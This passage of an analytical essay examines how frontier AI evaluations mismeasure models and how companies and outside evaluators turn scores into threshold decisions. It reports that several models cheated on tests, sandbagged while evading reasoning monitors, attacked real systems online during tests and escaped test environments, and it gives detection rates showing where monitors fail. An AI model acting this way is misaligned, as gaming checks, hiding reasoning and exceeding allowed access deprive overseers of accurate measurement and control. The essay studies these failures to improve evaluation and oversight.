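Ramez Naam draws nearly the opposite lesson from what companies have published. He extrapolates from capability-index scores that the best models of 1 September should have had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which puts those estimates at 12 and nine minutes. When he extrapolates for the models the companies actually used, the results are still 33 and 41 times their figures. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

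But a horizon from delegated work differs from METR's in several ways. METR runs every model on the same tasks, whereas researchers choose what to hand over and give agents harder work as they improve, so the success rate can stay flat while the models get better. METR's task lengths come from skilled people who are new to the project. OpenAI's classifier estimates how long a task would take a person, and if the estimate assumes someone who already knows the company's systems, it will be much shorter for the same work.

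Some delegated tasks may also be impossible, because the instructions are wrong or the agent lacks access to something it needs. Even a few of these can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. In the earlier example, the model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours and a slope of 0.6. If 18% of all tasks are impossible, it has to succeed on almost 98% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon drops to 14 minutes, while its 50% horizon drops only to about 9.5 hours.

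Impossible tasks explain only part of the gap. Even if 18% of tasks were impossible, the model in the example would succeed on about 66% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded on only 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, even though OpenAI's newest models should be better than the one in the example. So agents probably perform a good deal worse on real research work than on benchmarks, though the gap is much smaller than a factor of 133.

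Naam's claim that the gap is growing is weaker. Between March and the autumn, unassisted success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46%, or about one logit. At 0.6 logits per doubling, the horizon doubled about 1.7 times in roughly seven months, or once every four months. The doubling time on METR's second suite is 3.6 months. Naam finds slow growth in the 80% horizon, which would be consistent with these estimates if a fixed share of tasks were impossible, because those tasks would hold down the 80% horizon however good the model became.

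Naam has no comparable data from Anthropic, whose models may do better. Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded on 76% of its hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, but this result can't be compared with OpenAI's figures without the lengths of those tasks.

Short horizons at work are also compatible with a doubling of the pace at Anthropic, because a researcher can run several agents at once and correct the ones that go wrong. An agent that needs one correction during an eight-hour task has not succeeded unassisted, but it may still have saved the researcher most of a day.

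## Why test scores can misstate what a model can do

A test can misstate what a model can do, even on the tasks it includes. Some errors hide an ability the model has, and others make it appear to have one it lacks. Repeating the test doesn't correct these errors, because they recur in every run.

### When evaluators don't get a model's best work

Weak elicitation lowers a model's score, whether the cause is a poorly designed scaffold, a budget that runs out too early or safety training that makes the model refuse.

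The time limit alone can decide whether a model passes a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company asked the model to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser. Astra could run up to 64 subagents, and the experts who supervised it gave no hints. It first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version that turned out to lack some security protections, and needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. An evaluator who stopped the run after a day would have recorded a failure.

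AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes both its measured ability and how fast frontier models seem to improve. The apparent rate of improvement would change if newer models made better use of the extra computing power. For example, if a higher limit raised an old model's score from 40% to 45% and a new model's from 50% to 70%, the new model's lead would grow from 10 points to 25.

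A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that the model solved nine of ten long cyber challenges at least once, although its average success rate was 59%. For an attacker who can retry, the first figure is more relevant.

Safeguards can hide even more of a model's capability. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that demonstrates a security flaw. Under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for verified defenders, it completed 92%. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5% with ordinary access and 90% under Daybreak Blue, so a tester with an ordinary account would have wrongly ranked Sol above Astra.

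Refusals cause the same problem in biology. OpenAI therefore reports a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, and compares both with a threshold based on how well experts do:

| Test | Score as recorded | Refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published protocols) | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
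| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished protocols) | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The adjustment changes the conclusion only for tacit knowledge. That test has 60 questions, so the scores correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. SecureBio's method, which excludes refused questions, would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. OpenAI's figure is an upper bound, since Astra would probably have got some of the refused questions wrong. OpenAI's figure also rises whenever a model refuses more questions, and OpenAI attributes some large jumps in Astra's scores mostly to safety training.

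A more direct remedy is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which rarely refuses. OpenAI did this for its three new tests of Critical biological ability. The helpful-only version did slightly better than the ordinary one on two tests and slightly worse on the third, and neither reached a threshold, so refusals probably don't explain the low scores. But a well-funded attacker with a copy of the weights could also train the model on the task itself, and a helpful-only version may not have had that training.

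A score can be wrong because the test is flawed. OpenAI stopped using a test made up of problems that had delayed its own major projects, partly because a review found that models could not have solved some of them under the test conditions.

Even a well-run test can produce a score that becomes too low after release, as new tools and scaffolds appear. For example, 26 days after OpenAI published the Astra card, it added an appendix on "dots", a line of always-on agents powered by the same model.

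### Sandbagging

A model could also do badly on purpose, or "sandbag", in which case a good scaffold and a generous budget would not help. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers this possibility. AISI found that models can sometimes sandbag when prompted to, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS.

Evaluators have mostly looked for sandbagging in a model's written reasoning. In 2025, METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, and the review helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't strategically underperforming. A year later, OpenAI's experiments gave much less reason to rely on this method.

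OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Another AI model then read Astra's reasoning on the questions Astra had newly got wrong and looked for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI told both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform and avoid detection, this monitor caught less than 11% of Astra's newly wrong answers and nearly 100% of Sol's.

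The test had 400 questions, so the drop in accuracy amounts to about 64 answers. The monitor would flag at most about seven of them. If it also wrongly flagged 2% of the other answers, about half of its flags would be false.

The monitor caught none of Astra's sandbagging on a set of software tasks. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which also sees the model's actions, caught 2.1% of it. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly.

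These experiments measure what Astra can do when instructed, and they don't show that it sandbags without being told to. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on WMDP and only mentioned the monitor, Astra did not try to hide what it was doing.

Training may be a better remedy for deliberate underperformance than detection. If evaluators train a model on correct answers to similar questions, a model that was holding back should improve after very few examples, while one that lacks the ability needs many more. In December 2025 AISI published an exercise that compared ten detection methods. One team trained some models to underperform, and a second team could not reliably identify them. Training on correct demonstrations brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes also raised the scores of models that had not been holding back, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was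 underperforming deliberately. This hardly matters for a capability threshold, because the higher score counts either way. The method requires correct answers, which evaluators often lack for open-ended research.

Developers can also train a model not to sandbag, but the effect may not last. In one experiment, a version of OpenAI's o4-mini trained against covert behaviour did not sandbag in any of 600 samples, but after further training to improve its capabilities, it sandbagged in 14 of 600. In many of those cases, the model had reasoned about how the test would grade it.

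### Answers the model has already seen

Contamination has the opposite effect. It occurs when a model's training data include a test's answers, or something close to them. If a share c of the questions has leaked, and the model gets all of those right and a share p of the rest, its score is

c + (1 − c)p

If a fifth of a test's questions have leaked and a model answers all of those correctly, a model that would otherwise score 60% scores 68%, and one that would otherwise score 5% scores 24%. Contamination therefore distorts scores most on hard tests, which are the ones evaluators rely on to show that a model has a dangerous ability.

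OpenAI suspects that contamination contributed to Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which uses publicly known flaws in a browser component. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. To check, OpenAI built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so memory can't explain the whole difference between them.

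Evaluators who test models on newly disclosed flaws have to keep replacing them, because the next model's training data may include them. Private material stays useful for longer. For example, SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its code, uses 19 programs that its makers wrote privately.

Leaks can also come from the test environment. In one biology test, the model was given sets of five proteins and had to pick out the ones that would bind to a target, without being told how many were right. Some early versions of Astra inferred from the name of a software setting that each set had exactly one right answer. OpenAI has retired the test, partly for this reason.

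A developer can produce a similar error without any leak by training on tasks that resemble those in the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered for the best models of 2025, and that the topic of each was public. A developer that trained on those topics could inflate its model's time horizon, perhaps by accident. If those 14 tasks alone determined the curve, solving nine instead of seven would raise the log-odds of success from 0 to 0.59. At a slope of 0.6 logits per doubling of task length, this would almost double the horizon.

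### Reward hacking and how to score it

Agents sometimes pass a test by cheating. In its assessment of four companies in early 2026, METR found that an agent had cheated in at least 16% of the apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours. If a model seems to pass half of such tasks but 16% of those passes are cheats, its real pass rate is 42%. Applying the same correction along a whole curve with a slope of 0.6 shortens a 16-hour horizon to 11 hours.

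The correction can be far larger for a model that cheats often. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated its horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
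| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR usually counts cheating runs as failures, which gives too low a figure if the model could have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding them left METR with no results for several informative long tasks, because the cheating was concentrated where the data matter most. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

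Even GPT-5.6 Sol's rank depends on whether its cheats count. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the usual rule, which doesn't count them, puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview. Counting them would put it far ahead of both.

Cheating is also common outside METR's tasks. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Rates differ greatly between models, so undetected cheating can distort comparisons. OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut in some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and ran the models without production safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs. A scorer who missed the cheating could easily have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol, the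 older model, was better at hacking.

Evaluators who score cheating as zero should also record what the cheating shows about the model's abilities. An agent that breaks into the test's own systems has failed the assigned task but has shown real skill at breaking into systems. When OpenAI's models compromised Hugging Face in July to cheat on a test, the break-in was better evidence of their cyber ability than the score they were trying to raise.

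Besides reviewing suspicious runs by hand, evaluators can make cheating harder. OpenAI now keeps ExploitGym offline and uses an AI judge to check that each success exploited the intended flaw. Clearer rules might also help, since METR believes that prompts and task wording influence how often models cheat. Rerunning a task after repairing it gives a better answer than any rule for rescoring the old runs.

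### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can raise or lower a test result. A model that recognises a test might hold back, or it might study the grading and find a way to cheat. In tests of behaviour, it might act more carefully than usual because it expects someone to check, or more recklessly because it thinks the situation isn't real.

OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for any reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task itself, including evaluation awareness. Its Astra card likens tests in which the model reasons this way to contaminated tests.

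Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for deception and sabotage in six artificial scenarios. At a high reasoning setting, 41.1% of Astra's samples contained reasoning that mentioned it was being tested, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

OpenAI tried to make its own test more realistic. It took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had each model continue from there while another AI model simulated the tools. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. Realism evidently helps, but both rates were still higher than the 0.76% in the original conversations, where the work was real. When a judge had to say which of two continuations was real, it chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time. It would choose a perfect simulation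 50% of the time.

In the simulation, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. It received about 57% fewer on the tasks in which neither model mentioned a test, which suggests that the improvement did not come from runs in which Astra said it suspected one.

Test awareness that a model doesn't mention is a bigger problem. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test. If it suspects one in half of all runs, its misbehaviour rate in real use is twice the measured rate. If it suspects one in 95% of runs but mentions this in only half, the real rate is 20 times the measured one, and evaluators can't see the difference in its reasoning. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo did not consider such low rates substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given how often Astra recognised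 the tests and how little time Apollo had.

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI put Astra in simulated cybersecurity tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went beyond the intended limits in 60 of 499 runs, in some cases attacking simulated open-source projects. It often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes spotted real inaccuracies in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the test overstates the danger. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted. AISI is running further experiments to find out how much believing it is in a simulation affects Astra's behaviour.

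OpenAI has a separate measure, "oversight gaming", for cases where awareness seems to have changed what the model did. An AI monitor reads the model's reasoning and judges whether thoughts about oversight led to the behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that this does not establish cause. A better test would run the same task with and without the clues that it is a test and compare the results.

Removing those clues is difficult. In April 2026 AISI described putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

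### Why reading the reasoning helps only partly

Most of these measurements of awareness, and many searches for sandbagging, depend on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. That reasoning is becoming less informative. Astra often writes shorter reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and leaves out evidence that a monitor needs.

Astra can also do more without writing down its reasoning. AISI estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra has a 50% time horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Contamination may have inflated Astra's figure, but deciding to give a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question presumably takes much less thought than solving a half-hour mathematics problem.

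Astra has more control over the reasoning it does write than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave the models instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of around 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and then answered correctly.

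OpenAI asked Astra to work on software while secretly solving mathematics problems that required long reasoning. A monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always noticed. A plan that needs a lot of thought therefore remains visible for now. Actions can also reveal an attack on another system even if the model writes nothing, but they are much less useful for detecting sandbagging, because a deliberate wrong answer looks just like an honest mistake.

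Outside evaluators may not see the model's reasoning at all. Companies often give them only a summary, and during AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks.

A model may also learn to stop writing down suspicious reasoning if a developer penalises it during training. METR was reassured that OpenAI did not train GPT-5.6 Sol in this way and that the company had caught and reported the model's fairly open misbehaviour. But it said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR says a test before release can't settle whether such models have improved or are hiding misbehaviour, because answering that takes deep access to a company's internal systems.

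### When a test harms outsiders

To find the most a model can do, evaluators remove its safeguards and give it realistic tools, which also makes the test more dangerous. On 28 July 2026, within days of OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, the government evaluator AISI detected unusual data transfers leaving its systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

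AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had not expected behaviour this severe and saw signs of possible deception. AISI stopped the tests and later changed the security of its test environment.

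Explicit limits seem to help. In AISI's later simulations with Astra, the share of runs that went out of bounds fell from 12% to 0.4% when the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet. Such a rule does little harm to a test of ability, but it would defeat a test of whether a model respects limits that nobody has spelled out. Even two runs in 500 are too many when the model can reach real systems.

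Testing a model without internet access is safer but less realistic. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. An agent that can't look up documentation, download a tool or read a recent paper will probably do worse than the same model would for a customer with internet access. The model may also infer from the lack of access that it is being tested.

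CSIS argues that safe tests cannot and should not reproduce real networks perfectly, and that evaluators should disclose what their tests leave out. Simulated websites can restore some of the realism, as in AISI's work with Astra, but a capable model may notice mistakes in them. Stored copies of real websites would contain fewer mistakes. A model could use them to read documentation, but evaluators could not use them to test an attack on a live service whose owners respond.

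## How the evidence becomes a decision, and who checks it

Test scores can be too high or too low for many reasons, so a score alone cannot establish whether a model has crossed a threshold. People at the company have to weigh the scores against whatever else they know about the model, often with a launch date approaching.

### Who decides, and how sure they have to be

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence and recommends which level to assign to a model and whether the safeguards are good enough. The company's leaders can accept or reject this advice, and a board committee oversees them. Anthropic's policy up to February 2026 gave the final decision to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, the executive in charge of applying the policy. Since then, Anthropic has set out its reasoning in risk reports. Neither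 company needs an outsider's agreement to decide that a model is below a threshold.

The two companies attach different consequences to crossing a threshold. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release at the High level, and during development at the Critical level. Anthropic mainly has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, and promises to delay development only in circumstances that depend partly on its competitors. Similarly, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards, as long as OpenAI says publicly that it is doing so.

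Neither policy gives a probability at which the company must act. A simple calculation shows why that matters. Suppose safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary cost F, a missed crossing does harm M, and p is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. Applying the safeguards is worthwhile when

pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F/(F + M)

If missing a crossing is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act once p, the probability of a crossing, exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. If the required response is so disruptive that a false alarm is half as bad as a miss, the company should act only once p exceeds 1/3. A company that waits until a crossing is more likely than not treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

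### Anthropic's February report and its staff survey

In its first risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its main evidence was the survey of 16 employees, which indicated that the model could not do an entry-level researcher's job. A model that can't do that job is unlikely to run a whole research programme.

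METR reviewed this argument and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Besides the small sample and coarse questions, METR pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It also found that Anthropic's summary of the results had wrongly counted one missing answer as a "no".

The mistake barely changes the statistics. If 16 randomly chosen employees all say no, then at 95% confidence at most 17% of the staff would have said yes. With 15 answers, the limit is 18%. But both figures describe only what employees believe, and a larger sample would not help if they all misjudged in the same way. The developers in METR's 2025 trial had overestimated how much AI helped them, which might make a unanimous "no" more convincing. But Anthropic's employees may have known what a "yes" would mean for their company, which could make their "no"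 less convincing.

METR's more important objection was that Anthropic's argument addressed whether a model could fully automate research, but AI could substantially speed up AI research long before that, which could also be dangerous. Even a perfect survey about replacing researchers would not have addressed this. METR recommended a larger survey with different framing and more finely graded answers, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning.

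METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that had appeared after the model's release. With only the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed. METR's own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but nobody could have used the absence of such reports to decide whether to release the model.

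Anthropic planned to revise its report in response, so METR published a second version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to cover the expected changes. An appendix describes the differences between the two versions. METR asks readers to use the original review, which assesses the report as Anthropic first submitted it. This is good practice, because a reader who saw only the corrected report could not tell how weak the first argument had been.

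### Anthropic's August report and the factor of two

Six months later, the main issue was the possibility that the February argument had left out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers Claude Mythos 5 and other models, including one it calls only "Model 2". According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the risk from automated research as low but was noticeably less confident than before.

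The public report and the private version that METR read differed on how much AI was speeding up research. The public report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

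No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. Suppose the standard error is about 20%, which is optimistic for this kind of measurement. If the true factor is equally likely to be above or below 1.97, there is a 47% chance that it exceeds 2. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high. If the most likely value is instead 1.7, the chance falls to about 19%. Either way, "not yet" may have been Anthropic's best guess, but it left out a substantial chance that the company had already reached the factor of two.

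Secrecy does not seem to explain the difference in wording. A competitor could learn very little about training better models from an admission that the true figure might be above two. Declaring the threshold crossed would also have had few consequences for Anthropic under its own policy, though it might have drawn attention from regulators and investors.

The public could follow the company's view only through a series of partial statements:

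| Date in 2026 | Source | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's public report | "Not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Anthropic's private report | Just below two, but plausibly above it |
| Late September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Early November | Anthropic's securities filing | The company "may imminently meet" its threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review | The models of 15 July had plausibly crossed it |
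| 10 November | Anthropic's announcement | The company has met it |

The September figure comes from Mowshowitz. "Less than two" and "at least 1.5" are both true of 1.97, but a reader of either statement would have imagined a different situation.

In its review, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. METR also thought the models might have crossed the threshold, which is compatible with low risk because an early-warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger. The delay is more troubling, since Anthropic announced the crossing nearly four months after the date METR's judgment applies to. If the company was progressing at twice its earlier pace, it made as much progress in that time as it would previously have made in almost eight months.

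Cotra went further than the review and concluded that Anthropic had already met its threshold. She based this on METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration, most of which METR attributed to AI. She took no part in METR's assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

The policy also requires a pace twice what would be expected today without AI, but METR's central figures imply only about 1.7 times. Whether Anthropic met this condition depends on how far the true pace is from those highly uncertain figures, or on what the company expected of its next models. Until its announcement, Anthropic had said only that it might soon cross the threshold. Sam McCandlish, its co-founder and responsible scaling officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. By November, Cotra and Anthropic disagreed more about when the company had crossed the threshold than about whether it was accelerating.

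### How OpenAI declared Astra Critical

On 7 August, a week before Anthropic published its report, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that a model can reach this level in either of two ways. It can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) against many hardened systems without human help. Or it can plan and carry out novel attacks on difficult targets, given only a high-level goal.

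Both companies thought a model might have crossed a threshold. Anthropic published its best guess that it had not reached a doubling, whereas OpenAI reported that it was unsure and applied safeguards while testing continued. OpenAI isolated its test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of the weights and monitored every agentic run. It stopped any work on the model that did not meet these conditions.

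Twenty-five days later, after more tests, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step direction. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical.

The most direct evidence was the browser test, in which Astra produced a working exploit against the official release after 41 hours in total. *Path to Astra, OpenAI의 Critical 사이버보안 임계선을 넘은 첫 모델 Astra* (2026), a post on a Korean programming forum, estimates that a skilled researcher needs several weeks to find one unknown flaw in a well-maintained browser, and about as long again to turn it into a complete attack.

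This crossing was easier to declare than Anthropic's, mainly because the test demonstrated something very close to the ability the threshold describes. An exploit either runs on the target or fails, and an expert can repeat the attack to check. OpenAI didn't have to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI. It still had to judge how far the result would extend to other targets, because one browser is not "many" systems.

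The decision was also easier because OpenAI could keep Astra and sell it once the safeguards were in place, and verified defenders had an obvious use for it. A company making a declaration about automated research has no comparable group of safe users to sell to, since the dangerous use is its own research programme. OpenAI published the system card two days after the announcement.

The designation was fairly easy to make, but it did not come early. Constantin notes that agents in OpenAI's evaluations had escaped their test environments at least three times in the preceding three weeks, with safeguards deliberately lowered. OpenAI also judged for itself whether its new safeguards were adequate. An outsider could verify the exploit far more easily than the claim that OpenAI could contain the model that wrote it.

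### What outside evaluators can see and publish

METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic, though Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR's September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 was also unpaid. Working unpaid avoids the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own examiner. But METR still depends on companies for access, and a company that dislikes a review can offer less of it next time.

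The terms vary widely between engagements, even with the same company. For Mythos 5.1, METR drafted its summary, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR approved the final text for the system card. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, before the company announced wider access for independent evaluators, and Anthropic could veto their review.

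| METR's work in 2026 | Main evidence from Anthropic | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 evaluation, September | Ten business days with the model, benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | Could edit the summary, subject to METR's approval |
| Misalignment review, October | Its internal risk report | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| Acceleration assessment, November | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Could redact non-public information, and withheld most of the key evidence |

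A company's right to veto publication can mislead the public even if every published review is honest. Suppose an evaluator writes ten reviews, three of them critical, and companies block those three. The public sees seven favourable reviews and has no reason to suspect that others exist. Evaluators can prevent this only if they are free to disclose that a company has blocked a review.

For the November assessment, Anthropic gave METR far more information than most evaluators get. This included data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the amount of computing power used for each type of training, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Brinsa reports that this access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic decided what non-public evidence METR could publish.

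Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR quotes the company as saying that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but he gave the same reason for them and argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

This argument has some merit, because if fast progress is the danger, publishing how to speed it up would make it worse. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial lead, so an outsider can't tell which motive was behind a particular redaction. The redactions also removed what readers most need to weigh METR's conclusions. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are missing from the public version. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic withheld the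 analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help show how much further progress could speed up.

METR had negotiated permission to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. METR concluded that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

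Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in it, can also request an external review of a risk report. Mowshowitz writes that the Trust had not done so for the August report. The report does include Claude's review of its misalignment assessment. A review by Anthropic's own model is quick and cheap to obtain but hardly independent.

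Governments have more leverage, but they have mostly used it around a model's release. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #77* reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, to allow for capability assessments. The public release followed about two weeks later. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about their cyber capabilities. Such interventions can delay a launch, but they don't let the government continuously monitor what a company's internal models are doing.

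### Proposals for regular audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes making deep access routine. Auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the company as a whole, including its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions, rather than one model at a time.

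The proposal has four assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon, which would give auditors more non-public information and make them less reliant on the company's statements. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

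METR's November assessment met much of the standard for level 2, since METR looked at raw internal data and questioned researchers about it. But METR worked from records and interviews that Anthropic supplied, so a determined company could still have misled it. METR said of one of its earlier reviews, in 2025, that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the process.

Because findings go out of date quickly, the proposal would also have each audit state the assumptions behind its conclusions. A conclusion would lapse automatically if one of its assumptions stopped being true. Auditors would combine periodic deep assessments with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents. Under such a rule, the finding "not yet by a factor of 2" might have come with an expiry date, or with a value of some internal indicator at which readers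 should stop relying on it.

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues would require them to disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and the industry. Standard contract terms would keep companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A new non-profit body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The paper does not settle who should pay, but calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI, who know the work well but whose organisations could gain from greater demand for audits.

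### Cost, capacity and secrecy

Cost is probably not the main obstacle to such audits. METR's acceleration assessment took the equivalent of two and a half people working for 11 weeks. Repeating it every quarter at four companies would take 440 person-weeks a year, the work of about ten people. Even at $500,000 per person, that would cost about $5 million a year, a trivial sum for the companies. Audits of biological, cyber and security risks would add to this, but would still cost far less than training a frontier model.

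Finding the auditors is harder. They have to understand frontier research well enough to question the people who do it, and AI companies offer the same people much higher pay. Brundage and colleagues warn that if the profession grows too quickly, audits could become a box-ticking exercise. Auditors would also need a permanent team at each company, because starting a new 11-week assessment every 13 weeks would leave only two weeks between assessments.

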